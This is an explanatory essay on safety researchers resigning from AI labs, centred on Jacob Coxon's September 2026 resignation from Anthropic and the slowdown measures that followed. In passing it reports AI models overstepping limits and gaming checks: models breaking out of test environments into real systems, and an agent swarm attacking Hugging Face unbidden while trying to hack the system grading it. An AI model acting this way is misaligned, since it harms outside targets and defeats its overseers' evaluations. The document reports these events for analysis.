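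Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, made a more pessimistic case in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagined a rushed company whose leaders would tolerate only precautions that took little time or money. He argued that even there, ten employees who took the danger seriously could set up monitoring of the company's AI systems and gather evidence of misbehaviour. If one of those ten resigns from a company with 1,000 researchers, the company loses a tenth of that effort but only a thousandth of its research staff, so the departure weakens the precautions far more than it slows the work.

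The career advice group 80,000 Hours has long treated safety jobs at frontier labs as potentially very valuable, while warning that other jobs there may do harm by speeding up the technology and that people can absorb their employer's outlook.

Turner responds to the argument for staying to keep a seat at the table by asking what that seat has achieved. Hassabis had one when Google signed the Pentagon contract, which Turner considers the clearest ethical line Google's AI work may ever face, and staff who objected got no binding concession. Turner adds that when people sign a pledge and stay after the company breaks it, managers learn that they can ignore the next pledge too. However, his evidence is one contract, signed under heavy government pressure, and staff may have more say over which tests a model has to pass. Their successes are also hard to count, because the news would rarely cover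 a dangerous release that a company quietly cancelled.

A researcher who stays also gives the company labour and credibility. Safety work can make a product more useful as well as safer. Leike helped develop the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which began partly as safety research and helped make ChatGPT good enough for hundreds of millions of users. A lab with respected safety researchers can point to them when a politician asks whether it is being careful, though their staying is weak evidence that it is.

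Staff who stay and object can also lose their jobs. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January 2026, soon after she opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about protecting children. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination and that her objections played no part. She denies the allegation. Neither outsiders nor colleagues deciding whether to speak up can tell who is right.

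The case for staying is strong for a researcher with a real say over safety tests or releases, but much weaker for one who mostly makes models more capable and hopes to have influence later. Turner's question is a fair test for both, as long as they allow for successes that nobody outside the lab would hear about.

### The departures nobody noticed

People remember Hinton and Leike because they explained why they resigned. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune that about half of the roughly 30 people at OpenAI who worked on the long-term safety of advanced AI had left. He did not think they had coordinated, and described them as individually giving up. Most published no warning, but OpenAI still lost their work and their objections, and their remaining colleagues had fewer allies in later arguments.

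The missing cases could bias the record in either direction. Known departures may be more effective than average, because silent ones rarely change a contract or a law. But someone who leaves quietly may have won a concession first and agreed not to discuss it, and a successful threat to resign would not appear as a departure.

| Departure | Given up | Disclosed | What followed | Traceable to the departure? |
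|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders, 2020–21 | Senior posts at OpenAI | Little | A new frontier lab; rivals adopted similar safety policies | The lab, yes; rivals' policies, partly; a faster race, probably |
| Hinton, 2023 | A post near the end of his career | No secrets | Wide publicity; no known change at Google | Some of the publicity |
| Sutskever, May 2024 | Post as OpenAI's chief scientist | Nothing critical | Team dissolved; safety committee created | Partly, together with Leike's |
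| Leike, May 2024 | Leadership of the safety team | Safety had lost out to products; computing power was short | The same | Partly; the promised computing power never came |
| Kokotajlo, April 2024 | Nearly $2 million put at risk, later kept | Restrictive exit terms | OpenAI dropped the terms; a federal bill followed | The terms, yes, with press coverage; the bill, partly |
| Brundage, October 2024 | Senior advisory post | A general warning that no lab was ready | Team dispersed; he later founded an auditing institute | The institute, largely |
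| Sharma, February 2026 | Senior safety post at Anthropic | A general warning | No known change | No |
| Hitzig, February 2026 | Research post at OpenAI | Specific objections to advertising | OpenAI went ahead | No |
| Kalinowski, March 2026 | Leadership of OpenAI's hardware work | Objections to the Pentagon deal | Contract amended, but announced before she left | No |
| Turner, June 2026 | Post at Google DeepMind, with no job to go to | How his internal campaign failed | Google kept the contract | No known effect |

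## The Coxon resignation of September 2026 and the slowdown measures that followed

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. By the end of November the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. No earlier resignation from an AI lab came so shortly before the kind of changes the person resigning wanted. However, several of the events that people associate with Coxon's resignation happened before it, which makes it harder to credit him with the changes.

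### What Coxon said and what he gave up

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were racing anyway because they trusted nobody else to be responsible. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that his objection to the companies' safety work was that it was too weak for the pressure they were under, not that it was fake. He also thought private companies should not decide on their own to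 build such systems. He said he was leaving the industry.

By his own account, Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and would have had to stay two more before any of his shares vested, or became his to keep after leaving. Axios' *Scoop* reported this the day after he resigned. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. The value of the shares he gave up is not public, but he could have kept some of them by waiting until November to post the same words, which is good evidence that he meant them.

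Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, but he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That only partly answers people who suspect that talk of dangerous AI is a way to advertise powerful AI, because anything that makes AI look powerful might also make OpenAI more valuable. But someone trying to raise OpenAI's share price would be unlikely to accuse the company of acting irresponsibly, or suggest a temporary ban on making models more capable, as Coxon did in his sixth post.

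Critics said he had been at Anthropic for even less time than he claimed. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, cites a report that he joined in July and critics who put his stay at six weeks. His stay can't have been shorter than that, because a list of signatories to an employees' letter gives Anthropic as his employer on 28 July. Either way, he had little time to see how the company behaved.

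Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His posts therefore gave outsiders very little to check, unlike Jan Leike's complaint in 2024 that his team at OpenAI was short of computing power. Coxon mostly reported his colleagues' belief that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

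ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) called Coxon a safety researcher, but his job was to help make models more capable. His resignation took that work away from Anthropic without giving it to a rival, because he was leaving the industry. But losing one recent recruit can hardly have delayed a company of Anthropic's size by more than a day or so. If the resignation had a larger effect, it was through what other people did after reading about it.

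### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which is research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. He replied publicly within a day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and was not clearly on track to get one.

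Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, posted his own thread, saying he spoke only for himself. He wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He said that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Of all the effects attributed to the resignation, these replies can be traced to it most confidently, since both men were responding to it. They should also have influenced an outsider's view more than the resignation did. With thousands of employees at the two companies, someone was likely to quit in protest, but very few people hold a job like Hubinger's, and he was admitting that his own field had not solved the problem it exists to solve.

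The belief was not new. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of it. But it was unusual for a senior employee to say that his company had no plan.

Coxon's first post reached a far larger audience than earlier resignation messages had. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. According to paddo, the first post had 169 million views by 13 September, compared with 6 million for Leike's resignation message and about 1 million for that of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026.

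paddo thinks the replies made the difference, because earlier leavers had met with silence from their former colleagues. That is possible, since Stanciuc's article was already quoting Hubinger early on Wednesday morning. But Coxon had also prepared his publicity. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting him 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. The public had also spent part of the summer reading about AI models that broke into companies' computers. Coxon told ABC News that he had not been hoping for a big response, and took the one he got as a sign of "the moment being ripe". Sharma left the same company seven months earlier, before those break-ins, and hardly anyone noticed, although his letter was also much vaguer.

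### The order of events

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, preserved the list of people who had signed the employees' letter by the end of its first day. Together with news reports and the companies' own statements, it gives this sequence:

- **28 July.** Employees of AI companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatories that day, of whom 867 gave their names. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Amodei, Hubinger and Coxon all signed.
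- **Over the summer.** OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Both said they were pausing some evaluations.
- **18 August.** OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. On 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.
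- **6 September.** Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had also signed the July letter, wrote in a blog post that racing towards recursive self-improvement was risky. He favoured voluntary steps to slow down, as well as rules that might bind every company.
- **8 September.** Coxon resigned.
- **12 September.** Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Sam Altman said he agreed.
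- **20 September.** OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that a research model had gained limited access to the internet.
- **29 September.** Six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI at the White House.
- **15 October.** Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access like an employee's. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in mid-November.
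- **30 November.** Amodei published a second essay, which disclosed the training delay.

The resignation can't have caused OpenAI's August pause or Pachocki's post, because both came before it. It could have caused the later events, but each has at least one other plausible cause.

### Why the companies slowed down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) named two things that had convinced him, neither of them Coxon's resignation. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack and had tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause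 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

METR's investigation of that attack is dated 26 August, less than three weeks before the essay. Mowshowitz had already written in August, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, that many people were becoming far more alarmed as they learned more about the attack. This could explain why Amodei published in September rather than July.

Coxon was reacting to some of the same things. He told Axios that the summer's incidents had made the danger evident, and that he quit because models were becoming harder to monitor while the pressure to win grew. As with the engineer who resigns after a laboratory accident, the effect of his resignation should be judged against what would have happened if he had stayed. The break-ins would still have happened and AI would still have been speeding up its own development, so Amodei would still have had both of his reasons.

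Amodei had also been moving in this direction for months. In June he called for government intervention to reduce the risks of AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026). Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that, before Coxon left, Anthropic wanted all the labs to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors. Amodei's September essay has the same title as the letter he had signed in July.

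The evidence about OpenAI is similar. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's reply to Amodei, in which Altman wrote that the need to pace the frontier had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks". Altman had a reason to say so, since he would probably not want to look as if a rival's former employee had pushed him into something. But Pachocki's post and the August pause support his account. OpenAI also started its new training run in August, so discussing a slower pace had not yet stopped it from building a more powerful model.

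The later measures had their own causes. A new incident led to OpenAI's pause on 20 September. The cause of Anthropic's training delay is less clear. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. Even if that is right, the delay could still have been a response to public pressure or to worried staff.

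### What the resignation may have added

Amodei had probably started work on the essay before 8 September, though nobody outside Anthropic can be sure. Four days is a short time to write a long essay, get a company to agree to let outside evaluators in, and line up support from competitors. paddo notes that four chief executives were involved in the launch.

Even so, Coxon may have affected when Amodei published the essay. An essay can stay in draft for months, particularly if it commits a company to something its rivals haven't agreed to do. More than 100 million people had just read that Anthropic was gambling with their lives, and the company was about to ask investors for money. That gave Amodei a good reason to publish that weekend. A draft from August would show that he had planned the essay, but not when he would have published it without the resignation. If he would have waited another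 month, the resignation brought the evaluators into Anthropic up to a month earlier.

The resignation may also have made it harder for Anthropic to do nothing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic should be subject to the same pressure. If a researcher leaves because Anthropic is not careful enough, and the head of its alignment research says he is right, some candidates will wonder whether the company deserves its reputation. Anthropic would then have a reason to do something visible and expensive, such as postponing a training run. This could plausibly explain how the resignation led to the delay, but no public evidence shows that Anthropic's managers reasoned this way.

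It is clearer that the resignation attracted attention. In July, six weeks before he resigned, Coxon was one of 1,134 people who signed a letter, and probably few people outside the industry noticed his name. When he resigned in September, people around the world read his posts. The comparison isn't perfect, because the posts were much more strongly worded than the letter's request for tools, and the public had learned more about the break-ins by then. But it supports the idea that a resignation can bring a message to more people than a signature can.

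The attention had some value for the people who stayed. In his third post, Coxon wrote that executives sounded sensible in the press but expressed fear in private. According to paddo, two members of OpenAI's safety staff then posted that they also thought the labs should slow down, and Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo also quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who called this a preference cascade, like those in Kuran's theory of revolutions. If so, it was fairly mild, because the July letter had already shown that many researchers, and several of their bosses, wanted to be able to slow down. The resignation changed how frankly some of them were willing to talk.

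This new frankness had limits. Hubinger and Marks gave opinions and apparently kept their jobs, but OpenAI fired three researchers that autumn over an alleged leak.

The resignation probably brought Amodei's essay forward by a few days to a few weeks and made many more people pay attention to it. He would probably have written it anyway. There is too little evidence to estimate, even roughly, how the resignation affected the measures that came later.

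### How much the measures slow the work

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, now runs the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI developments. His colleague Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the six-week training delay in Amodei's second essay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thought the group's model slightly underestimated the effect.

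That is one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. The delay applies to a single large training run, while Anthropic's other research continues, including most of the work that leads to dangerous capabilities. Its staff can still test ideas on smaller models and improve existing ones, so the run should benefit from what they learn before it starts in January.

Amodei also said that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland expects this to achieve more than the six weeks, although it sounds like a smaller sacrifice. If Anthropic kept doing this while AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks. The wait works better because it applies to every new model and interrupts the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next.

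Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He stresses that all these numbers are very uncertain.

These estimates allow a rough calculation of Coxon's contribution. Suppose his resignation raised the chance of the two-and-a-half-day training delay by ten percentage points. The expected delay would be about six hours. If it raised the chance of a law with a 60-day wait by just one percentage point, the expected delay from the law would be more than half a day. Both percentages are invented, and the two estimates measure slightly different things, but they suggest that a small effect on the law could matter more than a fairly large effect on what Anthropic does voluntarily.

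The training delay might make the project safer even if it hardly postpones the next model. Amodei wanted the time to improve the security around the company's models and their alignment, which could make the next model harder to steal and better behaved. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to working on alignment and safety. That would change what the company works on, possibly for longer than six weeks.

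### What the critics thought

Coxon welcomed Amodei's first essay, telling ABC News it was "a substantial step" towards the slowdown he had wanted. Others thought Amodei had agreed with the warning and then ignored it. paddo compared the two texts and found they agreed on the danger but not on what to do about it. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. In his second essay, Amodei said a pause was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. paddo concluded on 13 September that Amodei's agreement had "cost nothing and changed nothing". That was fair at the time, but less so by December, when Anthropic had evaluators on site and had postponed a training run.

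The most detailed criticism is about who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere, but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to put off selling shares in his company. Karpf argues that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic could drop any of them that got in its way. Amodei had compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud. He warns that evaluators who sit next to Anthropic's staff and earn a fraction of their pay will eventually apply for jobs there.

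The terms Anthropic announced in October address some of this. The company cannot veto what METR's staff publish, although it can require narrow redactions. But it let them in voluntarily, and no law stops it from asking them to leave. In his second essay, Amodei partly concedes Karpf's point by calling for a law requiring evaluators at every frontier lab.

*AI leaders beg* (Axios) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked that second plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Karpf was similarly suspicious of Amodei's motives but wanted tougher regulators, whereas Sacks advises a government that has preferred to work with the companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised that preference when the companies signed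 the accord.

The case for crediting Coxon is weaker if Amodei proposed the rules to help Anthropic against its competitors, because he would probably then have proposed them without any resignation. The same is true if he proposed them because he was worried. Coxon's influence is most plausible if Amodei was undecided, or was waiting for a moment when rivals and politicians would listen.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the strategy behind both essays. Amodei says Anthropic can pull other companies towards responsible behaviour, and does this best as the leader. Mowshowitz replies that by racing to stay ahead, Anthropic also pulls them towards superintelligence, which is a bad bargain if its best practices are still far from adequate. Coxon resigned over much the same argument. Lifland's group also wants to go further than Amodei. It thinks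 making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

### Effects on legislation and later resignations

Several politicians reacted to the resignation, but most of the bills were already under way. According to paddo, Senator Ted Cruz called Coxon's thread "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders had begun drafting a bill to pause AI development before Coxon resigned. He introduced it in September with Representative Greg Casar as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and it had not become law by early December. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes two other bills from August, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, said it was a response to models that escape their guardrails, and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example.

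On 13 September Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, urged lawmakers to "act urgently" on AI. By then Coxon's posts had been in the news for five days and Amodei's essay for one, so it is hard to say which he was responding to, if either. Senate talks on AI safety stalled later that month.

The White House accord came three weeks after the resignation. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories and describes the commitments as voluntary. Amodei says the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was less impressed and summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Public alarm over the resignation may have helped produce the accord, but its terms fell well short of what Coxon had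 asked for.

Coxon had also asked other researchers to consider whether to keep working on AI. Two people resigned from Google DeepMind in October, but over military contracts. One of them, Sofia Liguori, had signed the July letter, so she was worried about the pace of AI before Coxon left. If any of his colleagues at Anthropic also resigned, they did so quietly. Some who had been close to resigning may have stayed because Amodei announced that the company would slow down. In that case, the response to Coxon's resignation made further resignations over the same complaint less likely.
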